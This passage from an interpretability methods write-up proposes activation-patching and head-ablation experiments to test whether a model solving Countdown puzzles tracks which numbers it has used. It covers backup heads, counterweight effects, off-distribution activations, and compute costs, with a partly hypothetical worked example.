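The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 58 to 72 points. This formula assumes the two sets of puzzles are independent. If the same 200 puzzles receive both kinds of donor, the interval depends on how many puzzles flip with both, and could be as wide as 56 to 74 points.

The closest existing result is from Nagar and Tan. Their tic-tac-toe model switched to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 12 of 100 with random donors. The same formula gives a difference of 54 percentage points, with an interval of about 43 to 65. They did not vary the grader, so their study could not test whether a model learns the reward's rule.

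Patching can also work while a model writes out its reasoning. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that list items from a long text in order to count them. When the researchers copied the state from a later item in the list to an earlier one, the model jumped ahead to the item after the later one. This happened in 24 of 30 trials with a Qwen model and 21 of 30 with a Gemma model. When they patched in the run's own states as a comparison, it happened 0 and 2 times. These models evidently kept track of how far they had got, which is simpler than keeping track of which numbers are used up.

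Our invented result would be strong evidence that the model uses information about availability. But in the 50 pairs where the verdict did not flip, the model might be reaching it in a second way. The signal might also be specific to particular numbers. To test this, the researchers could use donors from unrelated puzzles where the number is still available. If the model represents availability in the same way for every number, these donors should flip the verdict too. The result also would not show that the model can apply a different limit, such as two uses per number. Finally, the researchers wrote the attempts, and the model might check its own attempts differently.

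### Removing one check and sparing the other

To find the parts of the model that track which numbers have been used, the researchers can look for attention heads that attend from the second 4 to the earlier 4 or to the puzzle's list, then rank them by their effect under patching. They should choose the heads on one set of puzzles and test them on another. Removing these heads should make the model accept 4 + 4 + 6 when only one 4 is available, but still reject attempts that miss the target.

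The reverse test is harder to interpret. Without its three verification heads, Lee and colleagues' model rejected correct solutions, so its verdicts would not reveal whether it still checks number use. The researchers should therefore look at the scores behind the verdicts. Suppose the score for "this" minus the score for "not" is 5 for a valid solution and −3 for one that repeats a number. If removing the target heads lowers these to −4 and −12, the model rejects both attempts, but the unchanged gap of 8 shows that repeats still count against an attempt.

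Removing random heads from the same layers provides a baseline for the general damage that removing heads causes. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* used this control while its models were generating text. Removing the heads that look up the next item raised the failure rate by 60 percentage points in the Qwen model and 80 in the Gemma model, compared with 10 and 6.7 points for random heads.

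### Backup components and counterweights

A model may keep working after an ablation because other parts compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* with GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much to this answer, but removing them changes the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each group separately.

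To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the main heads and measure how much more each remaining head now matters:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

A backup head has a small effect in the intact model and a large one after other heads are removed. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking requires two runs of the test set for each candidate head and two more for reference. Removing three of the Countdown model's 576 heads leaves 573 candidates, for a total of 1,148 runs.

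Removing heads one at a time can also show compensation building up. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the net response of backup heads in a 410-million-parameter model grew as the researchers removed its first ten retrieval heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. They argue that many of these parts already push against the main signal in the intact model, so that removing the signal also releases the opposing push. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of seven to nine billion parameters, changing the main signal gradually from its normal value (λ = 1) to the value it has for the opposite answer (λ = −1). The contribution of another part to the verdict then roughly follows a straight line:

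contribution = own + γλ

If own is 0 and γ is −2, for example, the part lowers the verdict's margin by 2 at the normal value, has no effect at λ = 0, and raises it by 2 when the signal is reversed. Of 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The effect of a part that switched on only after a loss would instead stay flat and then rise.

The Countdown experiment should reduce an attention head's output in steps as well as remove it completely. Setting the output to zero may push it far outside its usual range, whereas intermediate values keep it within that range.

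### Unnatural activations

Patching can create combinations of activations that never occur on ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the horizontal coordinate from (1, 0) and the vertical one from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Such a combination may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it may also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses.

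Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such false successes. They modified four language models by adding pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, then checked which interventions succeeded through those pathways. The distance between patched and natural activations did not reliably identify these cases, and on one task the standard distance measures did worse than chance.

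A better test restricted later neurons to their usual ranges and measured how much of the decision disappeared. It separated false successes from real ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons had left those ranges. When only the combination of their values was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no successes that relied on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons when the search had to avoid the direction known to carry the answer. The Countdown model belongs to the same family, so the experiment should repeat its successful patches with later neurons kept within their normal range. Copying whole activations between closely matched puzzles is also less risky than training a search to find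 whatever direction flips the verdict.

### Rules spread over many heads

A negative ablation result would be hard to interpret in a larger model. Lee and colleagues had to switch off hundreds of heads to disrupt checking in their 14-billion-parameter model, and removing that many may also damage arithmetic or reading. If tracking which numbers have been used also depends on many heads, the researchers might find no small set whose removal disables one check and spares the other, even though the model follows the rule. Patching is then the better test, because it can change the information without disabling the heads that carry it.

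The computation required also increases quickly. Testing 200 pairs with two donors at 36 layers and eight positions takes 115,200 runs per model, or 576,000 for all five. Each run on a three-billion-parameter model covers only a short text. For a model with 300 times as many parameters and traces 100 times as long, each run would take roughly 30,000 times as much computation, though less if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The longer traces would also have many more positions to search.

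Approximations can reduce the computation required. Gong and colleagues found that a version of their method that estimates effects from gradients, instead of removing each head, identified backups almost as well, with an AUC of 0.938 compared with 0.941. Researchers could use these estimates to choose a few hundred interventions and run only those in full. They would still need the model's weights and four separate training runs, so only the companies that own the strongest models could run the whole experiment on them.
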